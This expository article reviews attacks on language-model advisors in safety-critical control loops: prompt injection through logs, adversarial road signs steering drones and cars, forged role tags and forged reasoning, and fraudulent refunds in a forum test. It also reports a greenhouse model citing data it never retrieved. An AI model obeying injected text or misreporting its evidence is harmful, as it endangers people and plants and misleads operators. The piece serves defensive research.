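# Robustness of language-model advisors to misleading, misattributed and delayed input in safety-critical control loops

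## What a language-model advisor does in a control loop

A control loop keeps a physical process near a desired state. Sensors measure the process, a controller compares the measurements with a target, and actuators such as heaters, valves or switches push the process back towards it. A language-model advisor is a large language model added to such a loop. It reads measurements and text (logs, procedures, maintenance notes, messages from people) and recommends an action, which an automated controller or a human operator may carry out. Engineers want such an advisor because much of the information relevant to running a plant exists only in writing, which an ordinary controller cannot use. The ability to read text also creates the safety problem, because anyone who can give the model text has some influence over what it recommends, and the recommendation may lead to a physical change.

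Robustness here means that false text, false identities and outdated advice do not cause physical harm. Most of the direct evidence is from 2026, when researchers staged such attacks in quantum error correction, a simulated nuclear control room, electricity grids and road traffic.

### From a measurement to an actuator

The plant is the physical process being controlled, such as a reactor, a stretch of power line or a quantum memory. Industrial sites usually arrange the equipment around it in layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, places sensors and actuators at the bottom, local controllers just above them, then the supervisory systems that operators watch, and business networks at the top. Simple predictive models already run in the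 lower layers. Language models typically work in the business layers, perhaps on data exported from the plant. An advisor whose output reaches a controller therefore crosses a boundary that most sites have kept between language models and control equipment.

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a small greenhouse, an acrylic box about half a metre wide that held a live plant, a 100-watt heater and fans. At one step the air inside was at 27.1 °C, the target was 27.34 °C and the surroundings were at 22.6 °C. Software wrote these numbers into a question, added that the fan should run as little as possible, and pointed the model to a database from an earlier run under a conventional controller. The model retrieved past temperatures and heater settings from the database and answered that the heater should be on about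 30% of the time (a duty cycle of 0.30) and the fan off. Its stated reason was that the earlier run had used higher settings for larger increases in temperature.

At another step, the air was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31.0 °C, but this time the query for past data never ran. The model still issued a command, with the heater at 0.75 and the fan on, and cited "historical data" that it did not have. The air needed to warm by 2.6 °C, yet the fan is the greenhouse's main means of cooling. This failure occurred without any attack. Rasheed and colleagues suggest requiring the software to confirm that evidence exists before it passes on an action, and they leave hard safety checks around the model's output to future work.

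A gate is a check outside the advisor that determines whether a recommended action may go ahead. It can be a fixed rule, a statistical test, a simulation of the plant or a person with authority to refuse. With a gate in place, the advisor only proposes actions. If the gate rejects a proposal, the incumbent action, meaning the current setting, stays in force.

### Three roles for the model

In the greenhouse, the model wrote the actuator commands itself. This works only when the controlled system responds slowly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, puts practical response times at seconds to minutes and rules out the millisecond-scale feedback that many machines need.

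More often the model adjusts the setpoints, limits or tuning of a conventional controller, which does the fast work. LanguageMPC, a driving system in the survey, turns a language model's high-level decisions into new parameters for a controller that plans by predicting the vehicle's motion a short way ahead. Özgüler (2026), in *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, gives the advisor a similar role in a quantum memory, which needs repeated checks for errors and a recovery operation to correct them. The advisor proposes a change to the recovery operation while the existing one keeps running, and it does not have to answer in every round of checks.

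In the third role, the model advises a person. CISA recommends feeding the output of such passive systems into a site's existing change-management process, and urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions, citing unreliability and invented facts. They list prompt injection separately, among the cybersecurity risks. A person in the loop is weaker protection than it sounds, because an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen adds little besides delay. The same guidance also warns that people who rely on an AI system can miss safety-critical information when the system misses it.

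Some systems mix the roles. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room in which five language-model agents operate the plant as a team. Low-impact actions take effect directly, and higher-impact ones wait for approval from a rule-based stand-in for a human console.

It is hard to say how many real sites run anything like this. The best available figures come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training organization. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) announced the survey as a webcast shared with the security vendor OPSWAT. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 37% of organizations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimization or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems,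 mostly through a cloud connection, and another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could. If the question about write access concerned only the 37%, then at most about one organization in ten knowingly runs AI that can write to its control systems. The survey covers AI of every kind, so the share using a language model this way is smaller by an unknown amount. The published account does not give the number of respondents.

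Respondents may be uncertain because these systems usually combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and the SANS report found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a similar gap in a vendor-sponsored survey from July, in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

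### The slow-supervisor model

Du and Chan give the second role a mathematical form. At certain moments $t_k$ the system calls the language model $\Lambda$, which reads the available data $D$ and a context $c$ (goals in plain language, earlier exchanges) and returns a set of parameters:

$$\theta(t_k) = \Lambda\big(D(t_k),\, c(t_k)\big)$$

The parameters might be a target temperature, a limit on speed or a controller gain. Between calls the fast controller computes its command $u$ from the current state $x$ of the plant and from the parameters it last received:

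$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\, \theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

So the controller responds to the plant continuously while its parameters stay frozen until the next call. (The full version also includes estimates of neighbouring subsystems, which matter for networks of machines.)

Control engineers have long studied loops that run over unreliable networks, and Du and Chan map the language model's defects onto problems that this theory already covers. The model's response time acts as a delay, because its answer is based on data from before the call began. A failed or timed-out call acts as a lost packet, and the controller keeps its old parameters. Because the model writes numbers as discrete tokens, its output behaves like a rounded signal.

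A wrong answer needs separate treatment, because a wrong answer arrives looking like a right one. Du and Chan write it as the ideal value plus a deviation, and assume that large deviations are rare:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P\big(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon\big) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

Under the second expression, the probability that the deviation exceeds any given size $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta(\varepsilon)$. Suppose also that the command changes by at most $L$ units per unit change in the control law's parameters. Then a deviation $\delta$ shifts the command by at most $L\|\delta\|$. If the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded departure from normal, the plant stays in a region around its target. The region grows with the error bound and the time between calls.

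Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem. The stability argument needs a uniform bound on the language model's error, and no current method supplies one. The model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its own probabilities do not measure its error rate.

### When an attacker chooses the error

Even if someone established such a bound, it would not cover an attacker, because its probability refers to some population of situations, in practice the readings and messages engineers used to test the model.

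Suppose tests show that an advisor's recommended temperature is off by more than five degrees in one call out of a thousand. At one call a minute, ordinary operation produces one or two such errors a day, at scattered times, and the next call usually corrects each one. If an attacker finds a message that reliably causes such an error and sends it before every call, nearly every recommendation will be off by that much, even though the one-in-a-thousand rate is still correct for the test inputs. The attacker can also push the error in the same direction each time, so that successive errors add up instead of cancelling, and can wait to attack until the plant is already close to a limit.

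Holding the last parameters after a failed call is sensible when those parameters were good. But if the attacker influenced the last successful call, every later failure prolongs the bad setting.

The inequality $\|\Delta u\| \le L\|\delta\|$, where $\Delta u$ is the shift in the command, still holds no matter who chose $\delta$. If the controller refuses every setpoint outside a fixed range, the deviation has a maximum, and the stability argument can use that maximum instead of a probability. An attacker can still choose the worst value inside the range, which may do damage if engineers chose the range for normal conditions and conditions are not normal. Du and Chan similarly treat a safety filter that runs alongside the system as a required component, and write that a manipulated instruction becomes a manipulated actuation in a loop with physical effects.

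### What the attacker may control

Text is an attacker's most accessible route to the advisor. In an indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. For instance, a vendor's bulletin might contain a line addressed to the model instead of the maintenance staff. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. An attacker can also supply a false statement of fact instead of an instruction, and the model may then reason correctly from that false premise.

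An attacker may also pose as a manager, a regulator or a trusted program, delay messages so that advice may expire before anyone acts on it, or falsify measurements. Falsifying measurements is the most damaging of the four powers, since a gate that relies on the same sensors receives the same false values. Engineers call it false data injection when the measurements are designed to pass the usual tests for bad data.

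No study gives an attacker all of these powers at once, and each study's results hold only under its own restrictions. Özgüler lets the attacker write an external note that the advisor reads. The attacker cannot tamper with the trusted measurements, the separate evaluator that acts as the gate, or the operation applied after acceptance. The results also assume that the evaluator's clock is trustworthy and that the noise in the quantum device drifts no faster than an assumed limit. Özgüler tests failures of that drift limit separately from the attacks on advice.

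Lee and colleagues give the attacker more channels. The attacker can send messages that appear to come from outsiders such as regulators, from internal management or maintenance staff, from vendors, or from an auxiliary AI agent that the operators consult. Each channel checks a signature against a list of permitted ones. The attacker does not know the valid signatures but may try to forge them. A session lasts up to ten turns, and after each turn the attacker learns some of the effects of the last message. The attacker cannot write to the operators' internal message system, impersonate any of the five operators on it, alter the state of the plant or read the operators' standing instructions. Lee and colleagues also assume that the software that classifies actions and blocks forbidden ones works correctly, although it would also be a target in a real plant.

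### Proposal, activation and harm

A misleading message can damage the plant only after several events that are easy to confuse. The advisor may make a bad recommendation, which the gate may reject. If the gate accepts it, the controller applies it to the plant. This step is called activation, and it may or may not harm the plant.

Özgüler distinguishes harmful proposals from harmful activations. A harmful proposal recommends a recovery operation with a greater simulated risk than the incumbent's. A harmful activation also requires the evaluator to accept that proposal. An attacker can therefore mislead the advisor every time without any physical effect, as long as the evaluator rejects the harmful proposals.

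In the nuclear simulation, fixed rules assign each action a level of authority based on the type of action, the subsystem it affects and the state of the plant. The agents cannot relabel a serious action as routine. A control action on a safety-class subsystem has a higher level in an emergency than in normal operation, and the rules always forbid attempts to disable a safety subsystem. If an attacker persuades an agent to make such an attempt, the agent has failed as an advisor, but the plant is unchanged. Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator computes from the state of the plant. They log blocked actions, alarms and degraded functions, but do not count them as successes.

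The two studies also measure harm against different baselines. Özgüler compares the applied action with what the incumbent would have done, while Lee and colleagues check whether the plant crossed an absolute limit. An action that makes matters somewhat worse without crossing a limit is harmful on the first criterion but not the second. The reverse can happen when the plant starts out in an accident, as in some of the nuclear sessions, because it may cross a limit even if the action taken was better than leaving things alone. Percentages from the two studies therefore cannot be compared without adjusting for the different baselines.

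A low count of harmful activations is not enough to recommend a gate, because a gate that rejects every proposal activates no harmful ones but also discards every improvement the advisor offers. Özgüler therefore reports both the harmful updates that are blocked and the beneficial ones that get through. When the plant's current setting is getting worse, rejecting beneficial updates makes the plant less safe.

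## Misleading content in what the advisor reads

Misleading content is false or manipulative material in an advisor's input that changes what the advisor recommends for a given plant state. Manipulative material can create a false picture using only true statements, as when a maintenance summary lists every reassuring reading and omits the alarming one. The notes that Özgüler's attacker writes to the advisor of a quantum memory are misleading content when they change its recommendation.

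Hallucination differs from misleading input because the model produces the falsehood itself. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for actions based on fabricated or misinterpreted information. The greenhouse advisor hallucinated when it cited historical data it had never retrieved, and no filter on its input would have helped. An advisor that receives misleading content may read it correctly, reason well and still recommend the wrong thing.

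*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found across 126,000 conversations that classic principles of persuasion made three reasoning models more likely to break their safety rules. In a control loop, a harmful request often looks routine. Operators reduce coolant flow all the time, so a model has no general reason to refuse a request to do it. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection here.

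Misleading content usually makes a claim about the plant in words rather than replacing a measurement with a false number. A controller and a gate may both read a falsified sensor, but a note in a log usually reaches only the advisor, so a gate with correct measurements can still reject the resulting proposal. The distinction is not sharp, because a language model also reads numbers as text.

### How text changes the chosen action

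A hypothetical advisor sets the coolant flow for a chemical tank. The tank is at 84 °C, its limit is 90 °C, and the flow is at 60% of maximum. The advisor reads the temperature, the shift log and incoming messages, then returns a flow value in a fixed format. Software extracts the value and sends it to the controller.

Suppose a log entry contains a false instruction to lower the flow to 40%. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the model may treat the entry as part of its task. It then proposes 40% and may give the temperature no weight at all. (A forged sender, such as a plant manager, can make the instruction more convincing.)

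A false claim about an instrument can mislead the advisor without containing an instruction, so software that searches for hidden commands would find none. If the advisor reads in an entry that the thermometer has been reading 6 °C too high since its last calibration, it subtracts 6 from the displayed 84 °C, concludes that the tank is at 78 °C and proposes less cooling. Its reasoning is valid given the entry, so a person who reviews it may well approve it.

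Urgency works mainly by making the advisor skip steps. An advisor that would otherwise ask for a second reading or look up the procedure may decide at once from the information it already has, including the attacker's message. A deadline has little effect on its own, so an attacker would normally combine it with a claim or an instruction.

Text the advisor reads can also disrupt its output format, regardless of what it concludes about the tank. If something in the log causes the model to add commentary or a second value, the software may fail to extract a flow setting. The current setting then stays in place, which is fine for a stable tank but dangerous for one that is heating up. Software that accepts the first number it finds is worse, because an attacker may be able to supply that number. Strict format checking prevents this but discards the advice from any call that fails the check.

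### Signs that redirect cars and drones

Some advisors read text through a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by placing readable signs in the scene. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or its software, but can query the same model beforehand and knows its standing instructions.

The attack first uses another language model to propose short phrases, test them on the target model and improve them based on the results. An optimizer then searches over the phrases and the sign's colours together, and keeps the combinations that most often produce the attacker's chosen answer across a set of images. It uses many images because the attacker does not know exactly what the camera will see. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, signs tuned to a single view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but only 48% on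 new images. Signs tuned to many views succeeded 73% of the time on those views and 71% on new images.

Burbano and colleagues tested three simulated or recorded tasks. A drone in an emergency had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. A driving system called DriveLM had to choose a manoeuvre from six camera views, for instance when pedestrians were crossing in front of the car. A drone tracking system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. They targeted GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. In a physical test, they placed printed paper signs on or beside a small robotic vehicle that blocked another vehicle's path. The correct command for the blocked vehicle was to stop.

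The table gives the share of images on which the model returned the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows are for images left out of the optimization.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Police-car search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
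| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so the columns without a sign are needed to judge how much the sign affected it. In the driving task, the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its error rate. GPT-4o was much more accurate without a sign but much easier to redirect with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition.

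The wording of a sign affected the attack's success more than its appearance did. In the police-car search, GPT-4o never gave the attacker's answer when the optimizer adjusted only the colours of a poorly chosen phrase, but a well-chosen phrase in plain colours succeeded 87% of the time. Colours still mattered in the landing task, where optimizing them raised the success rate from 26% to 73%. In the examples shown, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected the driving system, so a bystander might not understand the sign.

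In its explanation for the robot test, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and recommended doing so. A better camera would not have fixed this, because the model had already detected the hazard.

Most of these figures measure harmful proposals. Even the robot-car rates come from giving the model photographs that the researchers took from the vehicle's position, not from counting collisions. The closest thing to a measure of harmful activations comes from a simulated flight in which the model's answer determined where the drone landed, with no gate in between. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but adding a sign made it land on the roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs.

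### Small changes to the numbers in a prompt

In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied a related problem, false numerical data. They trained Llama2-13B, an older open model from Meta, to predict where a car on a German motorway would be over the next four seconds and whether it would change lanes. The prompt described the car's recent motion and the positions, speeds and accelerations of the vehicles around it.

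The attacker can alter one number about one neighbouring vehicle by up to 10%, for example by corrupting the radio messages that vehicles exchange. A search procedure starts with five candidate changes, combines and mutates them for about ten rounds, and keeps those that make the prediction worse. On 1,000 test scenes, the typical position error at four seconds rose from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, or 29%. The F1 score for lane-change predictions, which penalizes both missed and false predictions, fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so ordinary sensor noise would not have revealed the weakness.

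The lane-change errors look more serious than the extra 20 centimetres of error, which is probably tolerable on a motorway. Without an attack, the model recognized every case in which the car stayed in its lane, but under attack it recognized 76% of them. A vehicle that acts on a false prediction of a lane change might brake for no reason.

These results are close to a worst case. The search scores each change against the car's true future path, which the dataset contains but an attacker on the road would not know. It also needs dozens of queries per scene, while the scene changes within seconds. The experiment tests only the prediction, not how often a controller would turn a bad prediction into a dangerous manoeuvre.

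Wang and Liu trained a version of the model to write out its reasoning, and this version was more robust. Its position error rose by 12% and its lane-change score fell from 95 to 88. They suggest that explicit reasoning spreads the model's reliance over more of the input. Explicit reasoning would help less against a false claim like the one about the tank's thermometer, because sound reasoning from that claim leads to the wrong action.

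### Wrong guidance without an attacker

A maintenance engineer may misread a gauge, or a procedure may describe a pump that the plant replaced last year. Both errors are misleading under the definition above, which concerns the effect on the recommendation and not the writer's motive. Honest errors are less dangerous in one respect, because nobody times them for when the plant is near a limit. But they are harder to screen out by checking the sender, since a mistaken procedure comes from the right department with a valid signature.

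The advisor's best protection is to look for evidence that could contradict what it has read. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests this on websites with a benchmark called MIRAGE (unrelated to MIRAGE-Bench). The requests are harmless, but the evidence visible at first points to the wrong decision, and the agent has to search for the facts that settle the matter. The agents' score for correct reasoning stayed below 0.43 in every condition. Giving them a procedure to follow did not reliably help when what they found contradicted their first impression. This is discouraging for plant operators who hope to solve the problem with better written procedures, although deciding on a web page is very different from operating a pump.

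Considering a writer's motives would help an advisor detect deliberate deception. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that models discount biased sources fairly well in controlled tests but less well in realistic advertisements. This ability would not catch the error of an engineer who misreads a gauge, because the engineer has no motive to mislead.

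### Does skill at a task protect against bad advice?

Malicious advice can mislead models even on tasks they usually complete without advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on navigating dangerous websites, avoiding scams in online shops and deciding which changes to accept into a code repository. An outside source gave the model helpful advice in some runs and malicious advice in others. On average, the models succeeded in 71% of runs without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice.

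Across the 18 combinations of model and task, success without advice barely predicted success under malicious advice (correlation 0.28, p = 0.25). Without one combination, Gemini 3.6 Flash on the websites, the correlation is about −0.15. A single model's resistance can also vary widely between tasks. Under malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 60% of runs on the code task and in none on the websites, although its success rates without advice were similar, at 70% and 75%.

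I would not conclude that skill never helps.

The six models' unaided averages all lie between 67% and 74%, so the study has little power to detect an advantage for a much more capable model. Other evidence also suggests that more capable models aren't always more robust. Under attack, the lane-change score of Wang and Liu's 13-billion-parameter model fell from 92 to 81, nearly erasing its lead over the 7-billion-parameter version, which fell from 87 to 80. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) compared five models in grid worlds with noisy signals and changing rules, and found that a weaker model sometimes beat a stronger one because its strategy suited the uncertainty better. An operator who wants to know whether an advisor resists bad advice has to test that directly.

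Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the situations that the advised actions would lead to, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. The models could therefore tell the two apart when asked, yet they often followed the malicious advice. The researchers attribute this to excessive trust in others, which they suspect comes from training models to satisfy users. The ratings fit that explanation but do not establish where the trust comes from.

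Their proposed defense separates the two jobs. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice. A second, which never sees the advice, rates the result of that action as $v$. A third chooses an action independently. The software keeps a running estimate $\lambda$ of how useful the source is, starting at 0.5, and compares it with $\tau$, the model's estimated success rate without advice. When the two actions differ, it follows the source only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\tau$. With the study's settings, the update after the first message reduces to

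$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,v\,|v|$$

For a model with $\tau = 0.71$, the software follows a first piece of advice only if its rating is above about 0.92. Advice with the average helpful rating of 0.54 gives $\lambda = 0.57$, and the software ignores it. The source would have to send about four such messages in a row before the software followed one.

This arithmetic explains much of the result. Under malicious advice, the defense raised the success rate from 31% to 67%, close to the unaided 71%. Under helpful advice, it lowered the rate from 91% to 74%, leaving only about 3 of the 20 percentage points that helpful advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues describe the defense as retaining the benefit of good advice. A simpler defense, a sentence warning the model that advice may be manipulative, gave 49% under malicious advice and 76% under helpful advice.

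### A true warning in suspicious wording

Suppose a contractor standing next to the pipe sends the chemical tank's advisor a message in capital letters from an unfamiliar address. The contractor correctly reports that the flow meter has stuck and almost no coolant is reaching the tank, and rightly says the advisor must ignore the meter and order maximum flow immediately.

The message contains an instruction, a deadline and a claim that an instrument is faulty, so a filter trained on attacks would probably remove it. The definition correctly classifies it as not misleading, because it describes the plant accurately and improves the recommendation. But nobody can apply the definition by reading the message alone, since an attacker could send the same words when the meter was working.

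If all outside text were blocked, the tank would overheat. Burbano and colleagues object to simple defenses for vehicles for the same reason. Road workers direct traffic around hazards with handheld signs, and a car that cannot read them, or that obeys only authenticated senders, cannot respond properly. Authentication suits a closed group of known people, such as a household or perhaps a control room's permanent staff, but it fails on a public street or in a disaster, where a stranger may have the vital information. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given the system's physical state, surroundings and mission.

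Even outside control loops, language models have difficulty rejecting misinformation while still accepting valid corrections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan et al., 2025) tests both abilities. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of knowledge questions fell to 27% under sustained misleading persuasion. Making a model more resistant to persuasion would raise that accuracy but make the model worse at accepting corrections. *AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim) simulates a negotiation in which one model tries to extract money from another, and found that asking for verification was a better defense than refusing outright.

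To verify the message about the tank, the advisor can treat it as a reason to take a measurement. If coolant has stopped flowing, the temperature should be rising faster than the flow meter's reading would predict, and a second thermometer can confirm the rise. The advisor could also propose more cooling while it waits, provided that extra cooling is safe for the process. A drone that has to land has no similar option, because it must choose one of the roofs. Adding cooling before the check is complete also lets an attacker disrupt production with false alarms, though this may be acceptable when the alternative is an overheated tank. The check helps only if the sender cannot influence the instruments it uses and the result arrives before the tank reaches 90 °C.

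## False identity: who is speaking and what the evidence describes

Suppose the plant has two chemical tanks, A and B, and the advisor checks the contractor's warning about tank A against a thermometer on tank B. The reading is genuine, recent and steady, so the advisor trusts it and dismisses a true warning, even though the reading describes the wrong tank.

A gate must correctly identify three things before it allows an action: the sender of the message, the system the measurement describes, and the action the approval covers. Evidence identity is the match between a measurement record and the system and action someone cites it for. It fails in the example of the thermometer on tank B. Sender identity fails when a stranger signs a message as the plant manager and the advisor recommends less coolant on the manager's authority. Even when the sender and the measurement are correctly identified,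 the controller may apply the wrong action. For example, if the gate approves a cut in flow from 60% to 55% but the software behind it passes on only the word "approved", the controller may apply a different proposal that sets the flow to 40%.

### What signatures, nonces and bound records prove

A digital signature uses two keys, one that the sender keeps secret and one that the sender publishes. Software computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, since changing a single digit in the message makes the check fail.

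But the signature stays valid forever, so an attacker can record a signed order to cut the flow and send it again months later. A nonce, a random number used only once, prevents this. The gate includes a new nonce in each request and accepts only a signed answer that contains it. Nobody could have known the nonce earlier, so the signer must have produced the answer after the request.

Neither check would have caught the mix-up between the tanks. For that, the signed text has to name the system, and the approval has to name the action:

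$$\text{record} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{sensor}}(r, s, y, t), \qquad \text{approval} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{gate}}(r, s, a)$$

Here $r$ is the nonce, $s$ identifies the system, $y$ is the measured value, $t$ is the time of measurement and $a$ is the exact action. The gate rejects a record for tank A if $s$ identifies tank B. The controller compares $a$ with the command it is about to apply, so an approval for 55% cannot release a command for 40%. It also rejects any approval whose nonce it has already used. The record needs $t$ as well as $r$ because a sensor could put an old reading into a new answer.

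Özgüler's evaluator for quantum error correction makes similar checks without cryptography. It keeps a registry of calibration records, each with identifiers for the measurement run and the experiment, a request nonce and a timestamp. The advisor can pick an action from a fixed list and point to a record, but it cannot add records or change their timestamps. The evaluator rejects unknown records and future timestamps, and in tests it rejected every request with the wrong experiment or nonce. The registry and the checks run inside one software process, so an attacker who took over that process could defeat them. Özgüler leaves cryptographic authentication as separate work. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the controller applies exactly the action the evaluator assessed, which a real installation would have to enforce.

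None of these mechanisms makes a message true. A stuck flow meter, for example, can sign "60%" every second while no coolant flows. According to Özgüler, authenticity establishes where a measurement came from, while assumptions about the instrument and the plant establish what it supports. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) points out that an authorized vehicle in road traffic can likewise report a false position. A signature does reduce the number of people who can lie to the advisor, from anyone who can reach the channel to anyone who holds a key. The operator can also use it to identify which key to cancel after a false message.

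### Why the model is a poor judge of who is speaking

The software around a language model labels its input with role tags, which mark whether text is the developer's standing instructions (the system role), comes from the user, is data from a tool such as a database or web page, or was written by the model itself. Developers train models to obey the system and user roles and to treat tool text as information only. The tags do not guarantee that the model will identify the sender correctly, because they are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and the model has to learn what they mean.

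*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measured how well models learn this. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognize the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier rated the model's own reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the model's internal state followed the style of the writing and depended very little on the label.

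An advisor faces this conflict whenever a log entry sounds like an order from its operator. Ye and colleagues reproduced it by placing user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four open models, the classifier still assigned the text a 76–88% probability of coming from the user and at most a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

This confusion also predicts whether an attack works. The researchers hid the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They introduced it in 212 different ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the classifier rated least like a user, and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like one. The command never changed, so the difference cannot come from some requests looking more dangerous than others.

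An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. In the file-upload task, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every tested model except one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning that justified the upload raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewording the forged reasoning to remove the model's typical style while keeping the argument cut success from 61% to 10%. The models apparently treated the text as their own earlier conclusion and did not check the argument. This is worrying for an advisor whose protection depends on looking for evidence against what it reads.

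The classifier results cover four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and newer or larger models may separate the roles better. Even so, there is little reason to rely on the model to identify who is speaking, because the software that assembles the prompt can track which channel each line arrived on. If only the shift supervisor may authorize a lower coolant flow, ordinary code can check for the supervisor's signed authorization before it releases the proposal. This check doesn't depend on the advisor identifying the sender correctly, so it would also help against the attackers who pose as managers in the nuclear control-room simulation.

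### Forged boundaries between roles

Attackers can also imitate the tags by writing text inside a tool result that looks like the end of the tool's output and the start of a new user message. Software can remove known tags from incoming data, but the model may still respond to approximate copies or to tags in another developer's format.

One forum user ran an informal test of six such formats in 2026. The test instruction told Claude Opus 5 to drop the user's question and return a fixed phrase. The model always followed this instruction in a genuine user message and never followed it as plain text in a tool result. It complied in two of six trials when a generic false boundary surrounded the instruction, and in five of six when the boundary imitated the format of Meta's Llama 3.

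The tester then ran the attacks on sixteen large open models, with 31 to 675 billion parameters. Size did not predict resistance. The largest, Mistral Large 3, failed 80 of 90 trials, while a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, tested separately, resisted every attack. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss also failed 80 of 90 trials each. Resistance improved with size in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, where the attacks succeeded in 94% of trials on the smallest version and 34% on the largest. The tester suspects that laboratories put more security training into their flagship models, which would produce a trend within a family but would not make size a useful guide across families.

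In another part of the test, the model acted as a support agent that could issue refunds, and the attacker's text was in a customer's ticket. Twelve of the sixteen models issued at least one fraudulent refund, and fraudulent refunds occurred in 34 of the 144 trials. This part is closer to a control loop than the fixed-phrase part because the model's output triggered a tool call, although no real money moved.

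These results show that the failure occurs, but the rates are weak evidence. Mistral Large 3 also obeyed the instruction without any false boundary, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of forged tags. Many of the large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so total size is a poor measure of their scale. The fixed phrase was an obvious sign of a test, and one model's written reasoning included speculation about what the grader might want. The forum's automated screening rejected the write-up under a rule against text written with language models, so it has not had even the informal review that a published post receives.

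### Replayed and cloned voices on aviation radio

Air traffic controllers speak to pilots over radio channels with no encryption or authentication. According to SKYbrary's *Unauthorised Use of ATC Frequency*, an aviation-safety reference page, anyone with a radio that covers 118–137 MHz can listen and transmit. AIN's *Weaponized ATC Calls Threaten African Air Safety* (2024) describes at least ten reports of fake air traffic controllers on frequencies for Somali airspace, some of whom told pilots to climb or descend. AirlineGeeks' *‘Malicious’ Radio Transmissions Heard During Aircraft Emergency* (2025) reports that at Cincinnati in April 2025, someone told a pilot to "go around" (abandon the landing), and the air traffic controller later denied giving the instruction.

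An attacker can impersonate an air traffic controller by replaying a recording or cloning a voice. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who records a genuine clearance and transmits it again later. The voice and phrasing are genuine, but the time, and perhaps the aircraft, is wrong. Voice-cloning software removes the need for a recording of a suitable clearance. AIN (2025) reports a conference demonstration in which a cloned ground controller's voice cleared one airliner to cross a runway where another was about to land. The conference speaker noted that radio transmission hides the flaws in a cloned voice.

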